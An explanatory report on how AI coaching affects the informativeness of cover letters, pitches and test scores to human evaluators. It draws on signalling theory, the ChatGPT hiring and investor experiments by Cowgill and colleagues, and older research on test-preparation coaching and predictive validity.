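# Does AI coaching help applicants game human gatekeepers?

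## What evaluators learn from an application, and what AI coaches change

Evaluators, also called gatekeepers in this report, judge applicants for jobs, university places and funding without being able to see the qualities they most want to know about. A recruiter wants to know how good an engineer is before hiring her, an admissions officer how well a student will do over the whole degree, and an investor whether a founder can run a company. They rely on signals, which are things they can see, such as a letter, an essay or an interview answer, that carry some information about those qualities. Many applicants now prepare these signals with an AI coach, meaning any AI tool that edits, writes, advises or rehearses to help a person do better with an evaluator. Whether this coaching makes the signals less informative depends on why they were informative in the first place.

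Suppose an engineer spends an evening on one cover letter. She reads the job posting closely, picks her two most relevant projects, and explains in her own words why they fit. A recruiter who knew she had worked alone could infer that she understood the posting, can write a clear paragraph, and wanted the job enough to give up the evening. Now suppose she pastes the posting and her résumé into a chatbot and sends what comes back. The letter may look much the same. The recruiter still learns the facts in it, some of which a phone call can confirm, but can no longer make the other inferences, because an applicant with little understanding of the posting or interest in the job could have sent an equally good letter. The recruiter also can't reliably tell which of the two letters has arrived. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) starts from this problem, using an economic model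 in which the employer sees the letter but not how the applicant produced it.

### Why a costly letter carries information

*Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), gives the standard account. It compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays first and discovers the worker's productivity later. Applicants can change some of what the employer sees, and Spence argues that these signals are informative only if they cost able people less to send than they cost others. Cost includes time and tedium as well as money.

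In Spence's example, members of a less able group each produce 1 for the employer and members of a more able group each produce 2. The signal is education, but the same arithmetic applies to effort put into an application. Reaching level *y* of the signal costs a less able person *y* and a more able person *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone who reaches a set level of the signal and 1 to everyone else.

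If the bar is 1.5, a less able applicant who clears it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gets by not trying. A more able applicant who clears it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more able applicants send the signal, the employer guesses correctly, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. Any bar between 1 and 2 sorts people perfectly, even if the signal doesn't make anyone better at the job.

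If a writing tool cuts both costs to a tenth, clearing the bar of 1.5 costs the less able applicant 0.15 and the more able one 0.075, so both clear it. If the groups are of equal size, the employer finds that letter-writers produce 1.5 on average and pays them 1.5. Everyone must still send the letter, because the employer assumes that an applicant without one produces 1, but the employer can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart. Spence had already found equilibria of this kind, in which job requirements are stable but carry no information.

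The employer could try raising the bar. At the new levels of effort, any bar between 10 and 20 would separate the groups again, because able applicants still need only half as much effort as the others to reach it. But nobody can write a cover letter ten times as well suited to a posting as a good one already is, and Spence noted that signalling also needs enough available levels of the signal in the right range of effort. If the tool does all the work, and applying takes both groups almost no effort, no bar separates them.

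In recent models, AI can either make it harder for strong applicants to stand out or make letters uninformative. In Vaccari's model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so over some range a weak applicant using AI can produce a better letter with less effort than a strong applicant writing by hand. To stand out, a strong applicant must then write a much better letter, which takes much more effort. If that effort outweighs the benefit of being recognized as strong, both groups can end up submitting the same letter. Otherwise, the employer learns as much as before, but the extra effort can exceed what the tool saved.

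Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, add that early work often builds skill as well as displaying it. In their model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. In one equilibrium, employers still judge every worker's ability correctly, but those who buy AI output work less than before and so build less skill. The strongest workers buy none and, unless AI output is very cheap, work harder than before. These results are deduced from assumed costs, not measured, but they show that AI can change applicants' ability without changing how accurately evaluators judge it.

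Spence's example gives a reason not to regret the loss of the old letter too much. With equal groups and no signal, everyone would earn 1.5. With the signal, the able net 1.25 after the cost of signaling, and the rest get 1. Both groups are worse off with the signal, so only better matching of people to jobs can justify its cost.

### Substance, surface and gaming

Evaluators want to learn about an applicant's substance, meaning their ability, knowledge or motivation. Surface is anything in an application that can improve while the substance stays the same. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a job interview. A candidate can give better answers either by learning material that would make her better at the job or by memorising answers to questions she found online.

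In one mathematical model, an applicant divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the results. If the applicant can score higher by moving effort from the actions the evaluator wants to other actions, no scoring rule will bring about the wanted effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the visible features is enough. An AI tool that makes surface improvements nearly effortless lets more applicants raise their scores by shifting effort in this way.

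Gaming means raising an evaluation without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make this exact by asking what a person's true quality would be if she changed her characteristics to suit the decision rule, given the characteristics she started with. Write *Y* for true quality. The improvement that a rule brings about is

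average *Y* after people adapt − average *Y* before they adapt,

and they classify a rule as encouraging improvement if the difference is positive and gaming if it is not. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the same response changes their score and nothing else. One cannot tell which by looking at the applications; it is a question about causes. The same goes for interview practice with a chatbot, which might produce a clearer thinker or only a smoother interviewee.

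Under this definition, gaming can make an evaluation more accurate. Suppose a recruiter underrates a good engineer because her grammar is poor, and an AI editor corrects it. Her evaluation rises but her engineering doesn't improve, so this counts as gaming, even though the recruiter's opinion of her is now more accurate. The term "gaming" therefore doesn't imply wrongdoing. Judging a coach requires measuring both whether applicants' substance improves and screening accuracy, which is how close evaluators' judgements come to applicants' true quality.

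Researchers seldom observe applicants' true quality, so they often rely on predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts later performance. It is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some application materials had low predictive validity long before chatbots. Niessen and Neumann (2022) cite a small meta-analysis from 2009 in which ratings of personal statements correlated at .13 with students' later grades. The ratings accounted for under 2% of the variation in grades (.13 squared), and the statements added almost nothing once admissions officers had test scores and earlier grades. Personal statements held so little information about future grades that an AI coach cannot remove much of it, though they may have carried information about motivation that grades do not capture.

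### Five kinds of help

"Using AI to apply" covers very different activities. A tool can correct text that the applicant wrote, write the text itself, or reword a résumé to match the keywords in the job posting. Software may be the first to read that résumé. An applicant tracking system (ATS) stores and searches applications, and some of these systems, as Xavier University's *Employers' Use of AI* explains to students, automatically pick out the résumés that best match the job criteria. A tool can also help the applicant rehearse for an interview, or prompt her with answers during it.

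Some employers already distinguish among these. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic was asking applicants to explain without AI why they wanted to work there, so that it could "evaluate your non-AI-assisted communication skills" (Fortune, 2025). By July it allowed them to use AI for editing. The table compares the rules in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), Anthropic's guide to using its AI model, with those in *AI Guidelines for Candidates*, from the financial services firm Fidelity.

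| Kind of help | What the applicant still does | Anthropic | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting text | Writes the draft | Yes, after a first draft of one's own | Yes, for grammar, proofreading and résumé formatting |
| Writing text | Supplies some facts | No | Not on the list of permitted uses |
| Matching keywords | Supplies the experience and chooses what to stress | Yes, for finding which experience fits the posting | Not on the list of permitted uses |
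| Rehearsing interviews | Practises, then answers alone | Yes | Yes |
| Prompting live | Repeats or adapts the tool's answers | No, unless the company says otherwise | No, unless the company says otherwise |

Both companies also keep AI out of assessments unless they say otherwise. The pattern is sensible because an applicant who has rehearsed with AI brings only what she has retained to the interview, whether that is a memorised script or a better grasp of her own work. If AI prompts her during the interview, she may retain nothing, and the interviewer is partly evaluating the tool. Harvard's *AI for Interviews and Offers*, a careers-service guide, recommends practice tools and tells students that they still have to think through their own experiences.

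Limits on AI help are easier to set than to enforce. An applicant who asks AI to polish a paragraph can get back a different one, and an employer who sees only the result has to trust the applicant about the draft. Some applicants also use AI during live interviews, though apparently not many. *The Truth About Gen AI & Job Seekers*, a survey by the recruitment company PeopleScout, found that 8% of AI-using candidates who had a live virtual interview used AI to help with it, and almost half of those had it running during the interview. That finding is based on a handful of people reporting their own behavior to a vendor.

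### Why it can matter who did the writing

So far, this report has treated the effort of writing only as a burden that happens to be informative. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes three reasons to care how someone produced a text.

Writing can be evidence, as in Spence's account. A student's carefully tailored email to a possible supervisor suggests real interest because it took work. Writing can also develop the writer. A teacher may set an essay because composing an argument improves the student's understanding, whether or not anyone learns anything from the grade. Finally, the act of writing can be part of what makes a text what it is. A machine-written apology may contain exactly the right words and still fail as an apology, because the recipient also wanted the other person to have thought about the hurt.

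Evaluators notice the loss of evidence at once. It also affects applicants who never used AI, because the availability of AI makes every letter weaker evidence. The loss of formation mainly affects the writers, especially novices, and appears slowly. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to repair the loss of evidence and neglect the loss of formation, because the evaluators who feel the first loss are also redesigning the process. For instance, replacing an essay with an oral exam restores evidence of what a student understands, but the student no longer practises building and revising a written argument.

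Research on applicants deals almost entirely with evidence and formation. Experimenters can measure evidence by comparing evaluators' judgements with known ability, and formation by testing people after the tool is gone. It is fair to ask whether a personal statement is still personal when a model wrote it, but a hiring experiment can't settle that question.

### Two opposed hypotheses

One view is that coaching makes it harder for evaluators to tell applicants apart. If weak applicants gain most from the tool, everyone's materials end up similarly strong. The most direct support from a real market comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which found that employers on Freelancer.com valued tailored proposals highly before chatbots spread, and much less afterwards.

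The other view is that much of the difference between applications never reflected ability. Some applicants write in their second language, and some have a parent or paid adviser who knows what recruiters like to read. On this view, a coach available to everyone removes this noise, so the evaluator sees ability more clearly.

Both could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a recruiter's impression of a letter is the applicant's score for substance plus a score for presentation. A strong engineer with clumsy English gets 7 − 3 = 4, and a weaker one with expert advice gets 5 + 1 = 6, so the recruiter picks the wrong person. If an editor raises the strong engineer's presentation score to +1, the totals become 8 and 6, and the recruiter picks correctly. A tool that writes both letters from scratch might bring both totals to 9, and the recruiter could not tell from the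 letters who is stronger.

Specialists in personnel selection are similarly divided. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI help with older forms of test coaching and argue that it could change average scores and predictive validity in several ways, some of which would benefit both employers and applicants. Mirowska replies in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long-Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage* that employers who allow AI help without rethinking what they are assessing may undermine their predictions of job performance and, later, their working relationships.

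Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, combined the two hypotheses in one model, where which one holds depends on how much AI helps applicants at different levels of expertise. They also ran experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants had ChatGPT, evaluators judged expertise less accurately on average, but more accurately for applicants from non-English-speaking countries.

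## When AI help hides differences between applicants and when it reveals them

The two hypotheses differ on who gains most from AI. Cowgill and colleagues express this difference as the covariance between an applicant's expertise and how much AI improves her pitch (a cover letter or a proposal to investors). The covariance is positive if experts tend to gain more than non-experts, negative if they tend to gain less, and zero if neither group tends to gain more. In the model, a small advantage for experts isn't enough for AI to help evaluators, because AI also adds noise.

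### Expertise, boost and noise

The model treats the quality of a pitch as a sum:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

Effort is whatever the applicant does to make the pitch look better, and its burden on the applicant grows with the square of the effort. Expertise is what the evaluator wants to find, and it improves the pitch directly because people who know a field find it easier to write well about it. The AI boost is the amount AI adds to this applicant's pitch when AI is available. Noise is everything else that affects the pitch, such as a lucky phrase or a bad morning. The evaluator knows whether AI is available and how much each term varies across applicants, but for any one applicant she sees only the total.

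The evaluator learns nothing about applicants from their effort here. An extra unit of effort is equally hard for every applicant and improves every pitch by the same amount, so they all choose the same effort and the evaluator subtracts it. She is left with a mix of expertise, boost and noise. In Spence's model, effort was informative because it was easier for able people.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and nobody has AI. If a pitch is 2 points better than average, the evaluator's best guess is that expertise and noise contributed equally, so she estimates the applicant's expertise at 1 point above average. Her estimate is always half the sum of expertise and noise, so its error is half the difference between them. The average squared error is therefore ¼ + ¼ = 0.50.

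The general rule uses ρ, the correlation between pitch quality and expertise. A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for. The evaluator's guess captures the share ρ² of the variation in expertise, and the rest is error:

average squared error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

In the example, half of the variation in pitches comes from expertise, so ρ² is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. An evaluator who ignored the pitches and always guessed the average would have an error of 1.

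With AI, the squared correlation becomes

ρ² = (variance of expertise + covariance)² ÷ (variance of expertise × variance of pitches)

and the variance of pitches is the variance of expertise, plus twice the covariance, plus the variance of the boost, plus the variance of the noise. The table applies this to the example.

| AI help | Variance of boost | Covariance with expertise | Variance of pitches | Average error |
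|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Same known boost for everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Boost varies, unrelated to expertise | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Weaker applicants gain more | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| Experts gain slightly more | 0.5 | +0.21 | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| Experts gain much more | 0.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 0.36 |

If AI gives every applicant the same boost and evaluators know its size, they lose no information, however large the boost is. For example, if AI adds 3 points to every pitch, an evaluator can subtract 3 points to recover the original scores. So better-looking applications don't by themselves show that evaluators are learning less.

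The other rows are easier to follow if the boost is split into two parts. One part rises or falls with expertise, which widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak applicants. The other part depends on things unrelated to expertise, perhaps practice with chatbots, and adds noise. At a covariance of +0.5, each extra point of expertise brings half a point of extra boost, so expertise counts 1.5 times as much in the pitch, while the noise variance rises only from 1 to 1.25. At −0.3, expertise counts 0.7 times as much and the noise variance rises to 1.41, and both changes make it harder for the evaluator to judge expertise.

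The two effects cancel at a covariance of about 0.21. Below that, AI makes screening worse even if it helps experts more than it helps others.

A tool that writes everyone an equally good letter also fits the model. It gives each applicant exactly what she lacks, so the boost has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −1. Expertise then cancels out of the pitch, and the error reaches 1. In principle, an even more negative covariance could help the evaluator again, because AI would lift non-experts so far past experts that a better pitch would be evidence of less expertise. In this example, that would require a boost with a variance above 4, and Cowgill and colleagues think such cases are unlikely.

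### Compression is not the same as lost information

In the model, the quality gap between strong and weak applicants' materials narrows (compression) whenever the covariance is negative. But pitches as a whole become more alike, meaning their total variance falls, only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost, which is −0.25 here.

Between −0.25 and +0.21, pitches vary *more* than they did before AI but are less informative about expertise. The third row of the table is an example. An employer who checked whether applications had started to look alike would find them more varied and might wrongly conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

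Compressing the differences between pitches doesn't always lose information, either. If AI halved every difference, including those due to noise, the evaluator could double the weight she gives to the remaining differences and judge exactly as well as before. Compression harms her judgment when the gap due to expertise shrinks but the noise doesn't.

### When only some applicants use AI

So far, the evaluator has known that every applicant had the AI tool. Suppose instead that only half of them have it, regardless of expertise, and that it adds exactly 1.4 points to any pitch. If the evaluator knows which half, she subtracts 1.4 points from their pitches and her error stays at 0.50.

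If she doesn't know who used AI, she can't tell whether a good pitch came from a stronger applicant or from one with a chatbot. The difference in AI use adds a variance of about 0.5 (1.4² × ½ × ½), as much as the varying boost did in the table. If she applies one formula to all pitches, her error is again about 0.60, even though the boost is the same for everyone who uses AI. She can only subtract the average boost of 0.7 from every pitch, so she overrates people who used AI by about 0.28 points and underrates people who didn't by the same amount.

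In an appendix, Cowgill and colleagues analyze this kind of hidden use and find that the covariance between expertise and AI *use* then has the role that the covariance between expertise and the boost had before. Telling evaluators who used AI therefore removes one source of error, but another remains because they still don't know how much the tool helped each person who used it.

Economists had described this problem before chatbots. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on it. Their later slides, *Improving Information*, include skill at manipulation, how much a person stands to gain, and willingness to cheat in gaming ability. The evaluator sees one action and can't tell which of the two differences produced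 it.

Their main result is that when people have more reason to game, or an easier way to do it, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done without gaming. As an invented example, suppose a letter's quality equals natural quality plus the stakes times gaming ability, where natural quality has a variance of 1 and gaming ability has a variance of 0.5. Raising the stakes from 1 to 2 then cuts natural quality's share of the variation in letters from two thirds to one third, with gaming ability accounting for the rest. Cheap AI could have the same effect as higher stakes if people differ in how well they exploit it.

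Gaming ability corresponds roughly to Cowgill and colleagues' AI boost, and the results of both models depend on whether people who have more of it are also better at the job. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik's follow-up, finds that a stronger positive correlation between gaming ability and job ability improves information, because it has much the same effect as making people more equal in gaming ability. It also considers an evaluator who values gaming ability for its own sake. An employer whose staff use AI all day may be in that position, since part of the boost would then reflect skill the job requires.

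In the worked example, with a covariance of zero, raising the variance of the boost from 0.5 to 8 raises the error from 0.60 to 0.90, and the pitch is then hardly worth reading. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) proves a broader result for an employer who also sees credentials and may adopt any hiring rule. The paper defines the best rule as the one that maximizes the value of the hires minus what applicants spend on inflating their materials. As applicants with equal credentials differ more in how easily they can inflate their materials, the best rule approaches hiring on credentials alone.

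Qian and Yu's proof assumes that, among people with equal credentials, gaming ability is unrelated to quality. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which would break that assumption. It can also fail if stronger applicants are better at gaming. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on Brazil, compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits with richer students preparing more. Yet the entrance-exam scores better predicted how students later did at university. Whether gaming hides quality depends on who does it, which has to be measured case by case.

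### The hiring and start-up experiments

Cowgill and colleagues tried to measure it for ChatGPT in the spring and summer of 2023. They recruited 343 writers and 801 evaluators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and split them about evenly between a hiring experiment and a start-up experiment. Writers in the hiring experiment had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both. Writers in the start-up experiment had been entrepreneurs in either retail or education.

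Each writer pitched for both fields, once as an expert and once as a non-expert. For the unfamiliar field, the researchers told writers to make their real experience sound as relevant as possible. Writers first wrote both pitches without ChatGPT. The researchers then encouraged them to open a free ChatGPT account and use it to improve each pitch, which gave four pitches per writer.

The evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches, about half of them AI-assisted. The researchers told them which pitches were AI-assisted, that some writers had no relevant background and were probably exaggerating, and that qualified and unqualified writers were equally likely to have used ChatGPT. For each pitch, evaluators chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, for the probability that the writer had really worked in the field. They also rated the pitch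 from 1 to 5 and said how much they would pay, up to $100, for more information.

"Expertise" here means work experience in the field, as recorded in participants' Prolific profiles. This is only a rough measure of ability, but it let the researchers check 6,438 judgements against a known answer. Using the same people as both experts and non-experts was also a good choice, because a writer's general fluency then can't be mistaken for expertise.

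The table gives the main averages. The rows that report experts and non-experts separately, and those on confident judgements, are calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the pitch (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Average probability given to experts | 47% | 47% |
| Average probability given to non-experts | 42% | 44% |
| Judgements that were confident and right | 22% | 19% |
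| Judgements that were confident and wrong | 17% | 16% |
| Average squared error | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Offer for more information | $37.27 | $39.37 |

Evaluators rated AI-assisted pitches slightly higher, but they put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% whether or not the pitch was written with ChatGPT. They evidently discounted the extra polish, much as the model's evaluator subtracts the average boost, but they couldn't tell whose polish to discount most. Without ChatGPT, they gave real experts a probability 4.9 percentage points higher than non-experts. With ChatGPT, the gap was only 3.0 points.

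### How much information ChatGPT removed

Cowgill and colleagues summarize the result as a rise of 4% to 9% in screening errors. Both ends of that range need some explanation.

The 9% is a change in the logarithm of the squared error. On that scale, a rise from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as a ninefold increase, while the larger rise from 0.49 to 0.81 counts as less than a doubling. The measure therefore responds mostly to the loss of confident, correct judgements, which did become rarer. Plain squared error rose by 0.003, or about 1%, which could easily be chance.

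The 4% measures how unsure evaluators were. In the model, uncertainty and error are equal on average because the evaluator knows exactly how much to trust a pitch. The real evaluators were overconfident. Their stated probabilities implied an average squared error of about 0.17, but their actual error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every pitch. People this overconfident may be better off if ChatGPT makes them less sure, so the 4% isn't clear evidence of worse judgement.

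The results were similar in a smaller comparison that used only the 1,636 judgements evaluators made before first switching between AI-assisted and unassisted pitches. Evaluators were again less certain when the writer had ChatGPT, but neither measure of squared error changed detectably.

The gap between experts and non-experts, which is closer to what an employer would care about, fell from 4.9 points to 3.0. That is a loss of more than a third of what evaluators could tell from these pitches. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that a fall of this size could also be chance, though experts' lead in ratings of pitch quality fell too, from 0.18 points to 0.13 on the five-point scale. ChatGPT most likely removed a substantial part of the information evaluators could get from the pitches, but there was very little to begin with. Even without ChatGPT, the correlation between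 evaluators' probabilities and the truth was only about 0.09.

Evaluators seem to have noticed. They offered 6% to 9% more for further information, or about $2.10 to $2.40 extra per pitch, when the writer had used ChatGPT. The information was a background check for job candidates and market research for start-ups. The evaluators didn't actually pay, so the direction of the change is more believable than the dollar amount.

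### Who gained more from ChatGPT

The researchers estimated the covariance between expertise and improvement by comparing ratings of each writer's pitches for the same field with and without ChatGPT. Across all writers, the covariance was −0.012 (p = 0.072). If expertise and improvement were unrelated, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. Since half the pitches came from experts, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the two groups' gains. Non-experts therefore gained about 0.05 points more than experts, who had led by only 0.18 points without ChatGPT.

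Pitches also became more alike. The variance of their ratings fell from 1.58 to 1.45, and the average pitch went from a high-school senior's reading level to a college senior's. Cowgill and colleagues take this as support for the model, in which pitches become more alike as non-experts catch up. But most of the fall in variance must have come from something else, because the catching-up they measured is too small. In the model, a covariance of −0.012 can lower the variance of ratings by at most 0.024, and the actual fall was about 0.14.

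ChatGPT may have helped badly written pitches most, whether or not an expert wrote them. This can't happen in the model, where the boost is assumed to be unrelated to noise. If it did happen, ChatGPT removed some noise along with some information, which would help explain why errors hardly grew.

The overall figure also combines two groups with opposite results. For writers from English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, South Africa, the UK and the US), the covariance was −0.034, so non-experts gained about 0.14 points more than experts. For writers from other countries, such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it was +0.056, so experts gained about 0.22 points more. Both estimates are clearly different from zero.

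Evaluators' accuracy changed accordingly. On the logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by about 0.17 for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered them by about the same amount for other writers. The difference between the groups is statistically significant on that measure. Evaluators' uncertainty shows the same pattern more weakly, and the group difference there could be due to chance.

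The researchers had expected something like this. A fluent English speaker with no background in education can keep asking ChatGPT questions until her pitch sounds like an insider's. Someone with weaker English finds it harder to steer the tool or catch its mistakes, unless she already knows the field and its English vocabulary, such as the names of software schools use. One result offers a little direct support for this. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts were about 4 percentage points more likely than non-experts to change the subject of a pitch when they revised it with ChatGPT. Other writers showed no such difference.

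The researchers also cite an informal demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram that shows the same effect in another field. Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them without knowing who had made which. Both did better with DALL·E, but the artist improved more because of knowing which techniques and painters to ask for.

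The finding about language is the best evidence here that AI can reveal differences between applicants, but it rests on about 93 writers, all with enough English to work on Prolific. It also concerns how accurately expertise can be recognized, not whether applicants succeed. ChatGPT raised the ratings of writers from non-English-speaking countries less than those of other writers, which the researchers note is the opposite of what their model predicts. An expert from Poland may therefore become easier to recognize as an expert but fall further behind the average British applicant in ratings.

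### What the experiments leave open

The evaluators knew which pitches were AI-assisted, but real recruiters usually don't. The experiments therefore measure only the error from not knowing how much AI helped, not the error from not knowing who used it, so they probably understate the loss in a market where only some applicants use AI. Some writers may also have secretly used ChatGPT for their "unaided" pitches, which would make the measured effect too small, although the researchers excluded those who admitted it.

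The design also makes it hard to say what caused the changes, because every AI-assisted pitch was a second draft and no group revised its pitches without AI. Some of the improvement, and some of the difference in who improved, might have come from revision alone. The stakes were also lower than in a real application. The researchers paid writers about $12 an hour and told evaluators that writers were being rewarded for convincing them, but someone who needs the job has more reason to polish a pitch. Galdin and Silbert's work on Freelancer.com is a better guide to what happens when applicants compete for real contracts.

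The results come from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, which is now several generations old. A better tool could move the covariance either way. If it can supply convincing detail about any field, non-experts gain more, and the outcome moves closer to the case where identical letters left the evaluator with an error of 1. If it draws out what applicants already know, experts gain more because they have more to give it. Cowgill and colleagues note that AI companies have some control over this, because they can build products that help weak applicants evade screening or help strong ones show their expertise.

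## What test preparation and interview coaching did before generative AI

Cowgill and colleagues could compare evaluators' judgements with writers' work histories, but not with how well the writers performed later. Applicants were taking courses for admissions tests and rehearsing for interviews decades before ChatGPT, and some studies of that coaching have checked whether coached applicants' scores still matched their later grades or work.

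### Three ways to raise a test score

A course can raise test scores by making the test familiar, improving the skills it is meant to measure, or teaching tricks that work only on that test. Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, draws this distinction for the SAT, an American college admissions test with maths and verbal sections, each scored from 200 to 800. These three kinds of coaching have different effects on predictive validity, which is how well scores predict later performance.

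Suppose that success at college depends on skill, and that a test score is the sum of skill, familiarity with the test, and luck. Suppose also that skill has a variance of 1, the other two each have a variance of 0.5, and all three are unrelated. Skill then accounts for half of the variation in scores and has a correlation of .71 with them.

If a short course makes everyone equally familiar with the test, familiarity no longer causes differences in scores. Skill then accounts for two thirds of the variation in scores, and the correlation between skill and scores rises to .82. The course is a form of gaming that makes the evaluation more accurate, like the AI editor that corrected the engineer's grammar.

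Suppose instead that a random half of the applicants learn tricks worth 1 point. As with hidden AI use, the difference between the two halves adds variance, here 0.25, and the correlation falls from .71 to .67. If everyone gained equally from the tricks, the correlation would not change.

A course that improves applicants' skills raises both their test scores and their later performance, so coached applicants do about as well at college as their scores predict, provided they keep those skills.

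Tricks barely reduce predictive validity when the gains are small. If half the applicants gain a quarter of a standard deviation from tricks, the correlation between scores and later performance falls by less than 1% of its value. Baydar found a similarly small effect in a simulation that used data from four colleges and counted only the gains from tricks. In that simulation, if the share of students taking courses rose by 1% a year, coaching accounted for a decline of no more than about 1% in the SAT's validity over ten years.

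### A randomised experiment in Israel

The best test of these ideas comes from Israel, where universities select students partly by the Psychometric Entrance Test. In *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998) studied 366 students at eight university preparation institutes. They randomly assigned 271 to a coaching course and 95 to a control group. The control group took the test twice, about six weeks apart, and could take the course afterwards.

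The researchers designed the course, partly because they expected commercial companies to refuse to join a study that might reveal how little their customers gained. The course took about 40 hours, split between class and home, and used mostly real test questions. Students learned, for instance, to sort verbal analogies into about ten types, such as "a was once b", then practised on timed questions. Only two of the 24 units dealt with general test-taking technique.

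Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar measured validity using students' average marks in Israel's school-leaving exams, which consist mainly of open-ended questions. They could obtain these marks for 274 students. The test scores in the table combine the verbal and quantitative sections, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100 in the original test population.

| | Coached (207 students) | Not coached (67 students) |
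|---|---|---|
| Average score, first test | 541 | 519 |
| Average score, second test | 566 | 519 |
| Correlation with exam marks, first test | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation with exam marks, second test | .47 | .60 |

Coaching raised scores by 24 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Predictive validity rose slightly, by about the same amount in both groups. The groups differed at the outset despite random assignment, but the result was similar when the researchers used only 136 coached students who resembled the control group.

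Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar's experiment rules out a large loss of predictive validity from coaching but not a modest one, so their conclusion that coaching doesn't affect validity is somewhat too strong. Their 90% confidence interval for the effect of coaching ran from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.10. Their test had an 89% chance of detecting a change of 0.15 in the coached group's true correlation, but only a 57% chance of detecting a change of 0.10.

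It is also weaker evidence than it seems of what the students learned. If a course teaches everyone the same tricks, the correlation within the coached group doesn't change, as in the example above. A better test compares coached and uncoached students who have the same score. If the course taught only tricks, the coached students should have lower exam marks, because part of their score reflects no skill.

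The researchers also made this comparison and found no statistically significant difference. But a rough calculation from their published averages puts the coached students about 1.4 marks lower, when there had been almost no gap on the first test. We would expect a gap of about that size if none of the 24-point gain carried over into exam marks. The gap could easily be due to chance, and the students had taken some of the exams before the course, so the course couldn't have improved those marks. Still, the experiment gives no positive evidence that the course taught anything beyond the test.

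The test can still be valid even if the whole gain came from tricks, because 24 points is small compared with the differences among students. Among all 274 students, coached and uncoached, the correlation between test scores and exam marks rose from .45 on the first test to .50 on the second.

Two older studies of larger gains, both reviewed by Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar, had opposite results. In 1976 Bashi gave a reasoning test to 4,559 Israeli Arab pupils who had never seen it, coached them for about an hour, and tested them again. Their scores rose by half to three quarters of a standard deviation and predicted school achievement slightly better than before. In 1965 Marron studied long preparatory programmes for American college admissions tests, where students gained about three quarters of a standard deviation. In some of the programmes with the largest gains, students later did worse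 at college than their scores predicted.

The source of the gain probably explains the difference. An hour is too short to teach much reasoning, so Bashi's pupils must have gained mainly from getting used to a strange test, which removes noise from the scores. Marron's students had months of preparation, and at least some of them seem to have learned to score well without becoming equally good students.

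### How much courses raised SAT scores

American test preparation companies have advertised gains of over 100 points on the two SAT sections combined, and some private tutors have claimed over 200. Briggs (2001), in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, used a national survey from around 1990 to estimate how much of such gains the courses caused. About 3,500 students in the survey had taken both the SAT and the PSAT, a similar, earlier test.

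On average, these students scored 60 points higher on the SAT than on the PSAT. They were older by then and had practised once. Briggs's figures imply that students who took a commercial course gained about 85 points and the others about 55. So at most about 30 points of the average coached student's gain came from the course.

Even 30 points overstates the effect of coaching, because students chose whether to take a course. Those who did tended to come from richer families, study more outside school and have parents who urged them to prepare. After adjusting for such differences, Briggs put the effect at 14 to 15 points in maths and 6 to 8 in the verbal section, or about 20 points in all. The average gain of 85 points that a company could truthfully advertise would be about four times the effect of its course.

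Other controlled studies found similar effects. Powers and Rock, whose 1999 study Briggs cites, estimated a combined effect of 21 to 34 points. Statistical adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences between students, such as determination, but a few researchers have assigned students to courses at random. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, lists five such reports from an earlier review by Betsy Jane Becker. Their median effect was 12 points in maths and 14 in the verbal section. Becker's average over all 70 results, including some from studies with no uncoached group, was 30 points per section.

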